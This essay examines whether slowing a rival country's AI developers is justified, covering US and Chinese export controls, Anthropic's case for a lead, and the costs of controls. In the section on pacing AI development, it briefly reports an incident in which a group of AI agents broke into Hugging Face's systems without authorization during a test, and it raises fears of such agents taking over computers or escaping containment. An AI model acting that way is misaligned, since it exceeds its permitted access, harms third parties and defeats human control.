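# Is it right to slow a rival country's AI developers? Keeping a lead, harming competitors and the value of cooperation

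## Background: how one country can slow another's AI developers

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. On tests of mathematics and programming, it came close to the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) for anyone to download, along with a paper on the method. Many American researchers praised the work. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the underlying model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within American export limits, and an argument followed in Washington over whether to tighten those limits. Dario Amodei, the head of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, wanted them tighter, though he described DeepSeek's staff as smart and curious researchers and said his worry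 was the government they answer to.

May a country hold back a foreign lab because of the government it works under, even if the lab has done nothing wrong? Since October 2022, American governments of both parties have acted as if it may, though they have wavered a good deal. China's government has meanwhile built up restrictions of its own.

A *lead* is the number of months by which one country's best models come out before equally capable models from the other. A country that wants a longer lead can speed up its own developers by paying for research, power stations and chip factories. It can also hinder the rival's developers, usually by denying them something they need. Or the two countries can agree on a common pace, which may leave the gap unchanged but affects how soon either side reaches the systems that both fear. In practice, one measure can combine these approaches. The GAIN AI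 Act would have sped up American companies at China's expense by giving them first call on AI chips before any went to China. Eastland recounts in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* how Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to keep the act out of the annual defence bill in 2025.

Governments trying to hold back a rival's AI developers by denying them resources have mostly denied them *compute*, the computing power, largely on specialised chips, that trains a model and runs it for users. Developers also need ideas, data and skilled people, but ideas spread through papers and staff who change jobs, and data and finished models are files that can be copied. Chips are easier to withhold because each one has to be manufactured, shipped and installed, and very few firms can do the manufacturing. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates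 them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government with authority over one of these firms, or influence over the country that hosts it, can interrupt the supply.

The legal tool is the *export control*, a law that forbids the sale of listed goods or technology to named countries or buyers, or requires a licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licence applications. Applications reviewed under a "presumption of denial" nearly always fail, while those under "case-by-case" review may succeed, so BIS can open or close a market by changing the review standard without changing the list of goods.

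### The instruments, and whom they hit

BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones, have needed a licence for export to China. The seller must get the licence, and the restriction hurts Nvidia and its competitor AMD as well as their customers. Because the rule depends on the chip and the country, it applies to a Chinese hospital's research group as well as to a weapons institute.

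Controls on chipmaking equipment work more slowly. They aim to keep Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC and Huawei from producing substitutes for the chips they cannot buy. They can also affect machines already installed, because lithography tools need repairs and software updates for years after the sale. The toolmakers bear some of the cost. ASML expects China to account for about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

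Much of the supply chain, including the Dutch company ASML, lies outside the United States. Washington restricts foreign sellers partly by persuading their governments to act (the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own licences for chipmaking tools in 2023) and partly through the "foreign direct product rule", which applies American law to certain goods made anywhere in the world with American technology or software. This also harms allied governments, which lose some of their say over their own exporters, and some of them resist. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November 2026 that his government was working to stop the latest American bill on the subject.

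BIS can also restrict sales to named firms. Sellers need a licence to supply companies on its Entity List with goods that fall under American export law. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and Zhipu, the AI lab now called Z.ai, since January 2025. The Pentagon keeps a separate list, the 1260H list, of companies that it believes assist China's military, but being on it does not in itself ban exports to a company. The US government does not seem to have had one settled view of which buyers were dangerous. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, used licensing data from a House committee to show that BIS had let Tencent buy 150,000 AI chips although the Pentagon had listed it in January 2025. BIS also approved sales to Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon listed those three firms in February 2026, removed them when it withdrew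 the list, and restored them in June.

A Chinese lab can use a chip that never enters China by renting time on it over the internet, for example in a data centre in Malaysia. Until recently, the controls dealt poorly with this. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice by restricting chip shipments. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that work as one. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, which agrees with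 the TPP score above (12,000,000 divided by 15,800 is about 759). Operators already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

The same rule now also requires most buyers of advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to get licences, because BIS thinks chips sent there are likely to end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for preapproved entities, and warns of immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers, who cannot qualify for one of the rule's two trusted categories.

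AI companies can refuse access to their models even when no law requires it. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China to its programming interface in mid-2024. Anthropic already refused customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the refusal to majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. These restrictions also affect ordinary programmers. NDTV reported in September 2026 that merchants on the Chinese shopping site Taobao serve them by selling ready-made Claude accounts and relaying their queries through servers abroad.

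Part of the companies' reason is *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, records the answers and often the reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. The second model gains much of the first one's ability for a fraction of the cost. Developers routinely distil their own models (DeepSeek released six small models distilled from R1). The dispute is about distilling another developer's model without permission. The US government has accused about half a dozen Chinese companies of doing this, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the Chinese government calls the accusations unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). So far, it is mostly the AI companies that try to prevent distillation, by looking for suspicious patterns of use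 and closing accounts. Members of Congress have proposed penalties, but as of mid-September 2026 the administration had declined to sanction any company for distillation or add one to the Entity List for it.

Controls on people and what they know affect individuals most directly. The October 2022 rules forbade American citizens and residents to help advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and some engineers had to choose between their job and their American citizenship. A presidential proclamation of 2020 bars entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military programmes. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of Chinese students in "critical fields", but by August President Trump was saying that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome. Under the "deemed export" rule in export law, sharing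 controlled technology with a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in the same office in California. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* points out that controls on an AI model can extend in this way to an American company's own foreign staff.

### American measures from October 2022 to December 2026

BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly. A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test, relied on TPP and on a chip's performance for its area, and extended the licence requirement well beyond China. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP is about half the 4,800 limit. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that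 by 2026 the licence requirement covered about 40 countries, plus Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different chip allowances, and it placed the first export control on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Chip companies and several allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind most of it, including the control on model weights, until the November 2026 rule.

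The administration changed its policy on chips for China itself more than once. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant them, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Late that year Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is considerably stronger than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. A rule of January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and its AMD equivalent with case-by-case review, and the government's share of revenue rose to 25 percent, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The Associated Press (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Says No Further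 Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, cautioned that an approval is not a completed sale, and Nvidia earned only $2.4 billion from H200s in China in the three months to October, about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue. In November it stopped shipping H200s to China, even under licences it already held.

At the start of December 2026, US rules bar exports of Blackwell and newer chips to China. The H200 may be exported there with a licence but isn't being shipped, and large-scale rental abroad also needs a licence. Officials disagree about the next step. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that the proper restrictions were in place. Nine days later the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten them if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as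 China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Congress may settle the matter first. In early December the leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose approval was needed cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported. None is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whatever the president decided, and restrict remote access to such chips. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to fit advanced chips with location tracking or another way to monitor where they are. The Dutch are fighting the MATCH Act, which would give American diplomats 150 days, with a possible extension of 90, to persuade allies to match American controls on chipmaking tools. Commerce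 would then have to impose those controls on foreign companies. An earlier draft would have banned ASML's engineers from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one would let them do so with permission. Beijing had already denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

In 2026 the American government also began to limit who outside the country could use American models, and the limits applied to allies as much as to China. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring permission before any foreign national, anywhere, used its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, trace the order to worries that bad actors could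 get around the models' safeguards. Commerce lifted it on 30 June after Anthropic made promises about security. OpenAI, under similar pressure, first released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved. In September, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the White House asked both companies to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous capabilities, until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1.

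### China's own restrictions

China's strongest instrument is its control of minerals, which has little to do with AI as such. Its companies refine most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors, missiles and drones. They also dominate the supply of several other minerals that chipmakers need, and make 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. In December 2024, China retaliated against wider American chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it went further and announced rare-earth licensing rules that would have applied even to foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, much as the American rule on foreign products does.

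Both measures are on hold under the trade truce that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, struck in late 2025. On 9 November 2026, Beijing extended the pause on the rare-earth controls by two months, to 10 January 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). The mineral ban is suspended until 27 January (The Straits Times, 2026, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*). China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures if Washington goes through with the November rule, which the ministry says breaks understandings between the two presidents. According to NDTV's report, the threat has previously pushed Trump to retreat from three-digit tariffs and thwarted a rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under American sanctions.

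China's government also tries to keep Chinese AI from leaving the country. Manus, a maker of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. At the end of that year, the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus. China's Commerce Ministry then reviewed the deal under its export-control and investment laws, and the government prohibited it in April 2026. In doing so, the government claimed authority over technology that had already left China with the people who made it.

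In July 2026 Chinese officials turned to the models themselves and talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October the Commerce Ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. It would restrict core technology, such as weights and source code, for models that meet two conditions. Developers must have trained the model on "important data" (data whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public order), and it must either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Running such a model on servers abroad would count as an export. The draft leaves out open-source technology already in the public domain and promises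 quick or automatic licences for other open-source exports, so it may have only a modest effect on labs that publish their weights, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The ministry's stated reasons are similar to Washington's. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), also in The Straits Times, quoted a spokesperson on preventing misuse and keeping AI "under human control".

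Some of Beijing's own measures slow Chinese labs, at least for a while, by limiting what they may buy. In 2025 regulators questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20 and discouraged companies from ordering it. After Washington allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing set up its own case-by-case import licences, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries only in August 2026. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American allowance is thought to be as many as 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Beijing's restrictions are meant to preserve demand for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Chinese regulators worried about data leaking abroad have also taken notice of traders who resell Claude accounts on Taobao, so a programmer in Shanghai who wants to use an American model may soon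 face opposition from both its developer and his own government.

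## The case for holding the rival back to keep a lead

Many Americans who want to deny China advanced chips simply want the United States to win. Dario Amodei's position is more complicated: he wants a long lead so that the United States can afford to slow down. He hasn't set the argument out as a list, but his essays and interviews, together with a paper from Anthropic, supply the premises. In its strongest form it goes like this:

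1. Very powerful AI will give whoever controls it great military and economic power, and it may arrive within a few years.
2. China's government would use that power to repress its own citizens and dominate other countries.
3. Developers need millions of advanced chips to build and run such AI, so a country that can't get the chips can't keep up.
4. The United States and its allies control the supply of those chips, and by withholding them they can keep a lead of one to two years.
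5. With a lead that long, the leader can spend part of it on making its own AI safe, and can negotiate with China from a position of strength.
6. People in China can still have the benefits, such as new medicines, because a company can sell the use of a model without handing over the model or the chips.

Therefore the United States should withhold the chips.

The claim about safety gives people outside America, including in China, a reason to want the American lead, since a carelessly built AI could harm them too. If the claim about sharing benefits is false, the controls might still protect the lead, but they would harm ordinary Chinese people much more and be harder to justify. The argument also assumes that the two countries couldn't get the same safety by agreeing to slow down together. Amodei thinks they probably couldn't, and gave his reasons in 2025.

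### Amodei's argument in early 2025

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argues that chip controls matter more as training methods improve. Amodei wrote it after DeepSeek released R1, when some people concluded that the controls had failed or no longer mattered because good models were now cheap. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, but said that companies put the savings into better models. If a new method cuts the cost of a model from $10 million to $5 million, the company still spends $10 million and gets a better model. On his account, DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, fit this trend. It came close to American models seven to ten months older and cost less to train. Better methods therefore make each chip more valuable, and a country without chips has more to lose as methods improve.

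Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He wanted export controls to keep Chinese labs from getting that many chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000, worth roughly $1 billion. Amodei didn't count its success as a failure of the controls, because he thought smugglers could hide trade on that scale but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion of it.

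If China got millions of chips, Amodei wrote, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. He doubted this would stay balanced, because China has a large industrial base and could probably put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China didn't get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have such models. He thought they might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI systems can eventually help build better ones.

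Amodei also wrote that he did not see DeepSeek as an adversary or want to single it out. (Whether a government can slow a company's work without targeting it is a question about means and side effects.) In a footnote, he added that the goal was to prevent military dominance, and that everyone, including people in authoritarian countries, should benefit from AI in science and medicine.

The essay contains nothing about making AI itself safe. It includes neither premise 5 nor any plan to slow down, and a reader who had only this text would take Amodei for a conventional national-security hawk. He had made the policy case a few weeks earlier in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal op-ed written with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The op-ed called for faster development at home as well as strong export controls.

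Amodei made the safety argument in February 2025, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. The host, Jordan Schneider, asked him how he had come to support export controls after warning for years about AI races. Amodei answered that two evenly matched countries would each have good reason to keep pushing ahead, whatever the danger. He also accepted as "absolutely correct" a standard objection to American safety laws, that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. He therefore thought America needed a lead before it could regulate, and he saw two ways to get one.

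Suppose, for illustration, that American labs will reach a dangerous level of capability in two years and Chinese labs in three. If the Americans speed up by six months, their lead grows from 12 months to 18, but they have only a year and a half to prepare. If they instead delay the Chinese labs by six months, their lead grows by the same amount and they still have two years to prepare. Amodei preferred hindering to accelerating because, on his account, hindering extends the lead without sacrificing caution, though he expected that the country would need some of both.

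He roughly estimated that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. He thought two years was about the largest lead anyone could get, and warned that the whole approach "may be futile". Whether a lead would improve safety in this way depends on how people behave once they have it.

He thought American companies could slow down together because Congress can bind them all with one law. No higher authority governs both the United States and China, and he described their relations as "Hobbesian international anarchy". He still favoured trying to cooperate, and guessed that treaties might make things 10 percent safer. He thought that making things much safer than that would require convincing evidence that AI endangered every country. He didn't think anyone had produced it, and he told people who wanted a pause that doing so was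 their most important task.

Amodei also explained how China could share in the benefits. An American company could run its model on its own computers and sell access to a Chinese drug developer working on a cancer treatment, while refusing requests about hydrogen bombs or the location of nuclear submarines. But in practice, Anthropic refuses Chinese customers. When the US government cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) reported alarm among foreign governments about relying on American AI at all.

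Amodei's argument depends on the kind of government China has and on when powerful AI arrives. He said in the interview that his view "would be completely different" if China had become more liberal over the previous 10 or 15 years. When Schneider raised Nvidia's argument that cutting off sales creates demand for Huawei's chips, Amodei agreed that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but thought this almost irrelevant because the critical period would come between 2026 and 2030. Someone who expects powerful AI in the 2040s could accept nearly everything else he said and still oppose the controls.

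### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In January 2026 Amodei wrote in another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and he ranked AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, although he runs one himself. The Decoder noted that he also favoured using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". That goes well beyond his stated goal of a year earlier, which was to deny them military dominance.

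Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the fullest account of what the company fears. Rulers who want to watch and punish a whole population have always needed many people to do it, and those people can refuse or change sides. Powerful AI could do the work without them. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. It also describes the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find weaknesses in software and chain them into an attack, and the company asks readers to imagine that a Chinese lab had built such a model first.

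The paper then describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. When American labs release a much stronger model, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and the United States has more leverage over Beijing on AI, trade and strategic questions. Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies.

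In the other scenario, Washington has left the gaps open. The paper's introduction warns that China might overtake America in this world, but in the scenario itself Chinese models are still a few months behind. China gains the advantage by putting those models to work faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling cheap data centres to poorer countries. So the two scenarios differ mainly in the size of the American lead, and by that measure the world of late 2026 looks like the bad one. In May, Anthropic said the lead was "at least several months". In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put it at six and a half months, averaged across dozens of tests.

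Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close behind American ones by smuggling chips, renting them in Southeast Asia and distilling American models. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If that is right, stopping these practices would leave Chinese labs with very little computing power, and the American lead would widen. The company therefore asks for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, a law stating that unauthorised distillation is illegal, and government help in selling American AI abroad.

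Anthropic does make the safety argument in the paper, warning that in a close race companies would release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese labs are less careful, and that only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. But nobody slows down in the paper's good scenario, and on its own the paper could serve as a plan for winning. Although Amodei wanted in 2025 to use up part of the lead, in this scenario it keeps growing, and none of the company's listed policies would make American labs use any of it. The paper also drops his proposal to sell Chinese drug developers time on American models.

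### Slowing down while keeping the controls

Four months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this would outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an attack that summer on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. During a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same failings could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet.

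Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* gives an example of such a limit, in which a model that could escape ordinary containment would have to pass certification before its developer went further. Competitors who agree to go slower may break antitrust law, so he asked the US government to sponsor the arrangement and exempt it. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he thought an agreed global pause was unlikely.

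Without such an agreement, he wrote, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead before Chinese projects pull ahead, so he wanted the lead "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backed for this purpose: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation.

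Amodei thought that an extra year or two of safety work before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. But Chinese models trail by about half a year, so by his own rule American companies couldn't take even one extra year on their own. They would need a longer lead first, or Chinese labs would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because they had fewer new American models to learn from.

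In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian questioned people in Washington who wanted tighter controls so that America could feel safe slowing down. None of them could say clearly when the lead would be long enough. She argues that the fear of losing to China persists even though tests consistently show China behind, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse. I think this is a serious problem for the safety argument in particular, because a lead adds no safety if nobody is ever willing to use it to slow down.

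In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He restated his third step as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He still rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

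Between 2025 and 2026, Amodei changed his mind about the danger of AI but hardly at all about China. In February 2025 he thought the evidence of danger was far too weak to make two superpowers hold back. By September 2026 recent events had persuaded him that American companies should slow down, though not stop. He also wanted to deny China more than before. In January 2025 he took no position on reports of distillation, but by 2026 he and his company were asking the government to act against it. Throughout, he has held that the lead must come first and that negotiations go better from strength. China's state newspaper Global Times responded to the September essay by accusing him of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

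### Other people who want the lead, and what they want it for

Others besides Amodei want a lead for the sake of safety. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, argues for building a lead over China and then using it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want a longer lead to give more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. They are less sure than Amodei that slowing down would do more good than harm, and recommend preparing to slow down without committing to it.

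The Trump administration wants the lead mostly in order to win. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", makes global dominance in AI the goal. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* collects similar statements from officials. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei starts from a similar estimate but concludes that America needs a bigger lead so that it has months to spare. When he called for a slowdown in September, Trump refused.

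People who want to win the AI race don't always want strict export controls. The Action Plan argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards, and a government can enlarge an ecosystem by selling chips as well as by withholding them from a rival. This may be part of why Trump let Nvidia sell the H200 to China and why Bessent saw no need for tighter rules.

A third group is concerned mainly with China's armed forces and intelligence services. It includes David Feith, a former National Security Council official, and Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead. People can hold this view simply because they believe that better AI makes for a better army and that China's army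 may one day fight America's. They need not expect AI to surpass humans or plan to use any of the lead to work on safety.

Security can also be a reason to limit restrictions. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, argues for restricting technology that threatens American security and leaving most other trade alone. He argues that China's dependence on the world economy gives its leaders more to lose by invading Taiwan. Cutting China off completely would leave them with less to lose.

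Because these groups want the lead for different purposes, evidence that defeats one group's argument may not affect the others. If American companies with a year's lead turned out to use none of it for safety, Amodei's argument would lose its main attraction, but Sacks would have no reason to mind. If the Chinese military could do everything it wanted with a few thousand smuggled chips, Chhabra's case would be much weaker, but controls might still keep Chinese labs from building the most powerful systems, which is what Amodei cares about most. And if a country that rushed to build very powerful AI were likely to lose control of it, winning the race would be worth little. That would count heavily against Hegseth's argument and in favour of a lead that someone is prepared to use for safety.

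### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic competes with the companies it wants Washington to hold back. It sells access to its models, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba offer cheaper ones, often free to download. Chip controls make it harder for these companies to train better models and serve more customers. A law against distillation would protect Anthropic's product, and government promotion of American AI would help sell it. In the paper's good scenario for 2028, American companies face little competition from Chinese ones outside a few autocracies.

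Anthropic has also been preparing to sell shares to the public, and has confidentially filed a draft prospectus with American regulators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the race, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. A company that is ahead has an obvious reason to favour an agreed limit on the pace of development, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". According to The Decoder, critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

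Other American companies gain from the idea of a race too, and several have used it to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the practice to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Unlike them, Anthropic asks for rules that would bind itself, and it gives up revenue by refusing Chinese customers. Amodei may well believe everything he writes, but many of the estimates in his argument come from him or his company, and some are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's paper gives no calculation for its claim that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

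## The case for outcompeting the rival without hindering it

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this debate, opposite to Anthropic's, because it loses customers under chip controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known opponent of the controls. He and several Washington think tanks have argued that America should stay ahead by working faster and selling its technology widely, including to China. They expect foreign sales to pay for American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. They also expect open competition to give everyone better and cheaper AI.

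Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) states the view most plainly. It recommends that the United States "outrun the competition" through domestic investment and "innovation-friendly" regulation, and warns that "tripping up rivals" can backfire.

Others would still hinder China in one respect, by selling it chips but not the technology to make them. James Lewis, who helped negotiate an international agreement on arms and technology exports, argues for this in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. So does *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, on the grounds that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". ITIF would also keep advanced chips out of China's military systems. This policy would spare Nvidia and put more of the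 cost on toolmakers such as ASML. ITIF admits that toolmakers would lose sales and wants friendly countries to make up for them.

Only a few companies sell advanced chips. Besides Nvidia, the main American seller is AMD, whose MI308 came under the same restriction as Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. AMD's shares fell 7.6 percent after the news and Nvidia's almost 7 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Brookings discloses donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which would all gain from lighter AI regulation at home. It says donations do not influence its authors' findings.

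### Do sales to China pay for American research?

Designing a new chip costs about the same however many copies the company sells. ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to cover such costs, so a company that loses foreign customers has less to spend on its next product. If a Chinese chipmaker wins those customers, it has more to spend on developing its own chips.

Lewis gives examples from earlier controls. After a Japanese company sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it build quieter submarines, Washington tightened its rules on American toolmakers, and most of them went out of business. After China learned about rockets by launching American satellites, Washington blocked satellite exports, and European manufacturers developed their own suppliers of parts. American software companies lost customers to foreign competitors until Washington stopped restricting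 strong encryption in 1999. In each case, though, buyers could turn to capable suppliers elsewhere, so we can't infer from these examples how soon Chinese chipmakers can replace Nvidia.

There is better evidence on what recent controls have cost American companies. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese companies and institutes to the Entity List and two related lists. They then used supply-chain records to find the American companies that had been selling to them.

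The economists first studied share prices in 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which BIS listed a customer of an American company. They compared the supplier's shares with what a standard model of the stock market predicted. By 20 days after the announcement, the shares had done 2.5 percent worse than predicted on average, a loss of $857 million per company. The study's headline figure of about $130 billion is this loss multiplied by the 156 companies in the sample, and it measures lost market value rather than lost sales.

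To separate the effect of the listings from that of other events, including the trade war of 2018 and 2019, Crosignani and colleagues compared each affected supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer at the time. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after it. Relative to the comparison group, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent, their workforce by 6.6 percent, and their operating profit by a quarter of its usual level. Banks also lent to them on worse terms.

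Affected suppliers lost more than their sales to listed customers. They also became 50 to 75 percent more likely to end relationships with other Chinese customers, perhaps because they feared that those customers would resell the goods or be listed next. They didn't replace the lost business with new customers in America or allied countries. American savers bore some of the cost too. In a later study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds holding more of the affected companies' shares performed worse.

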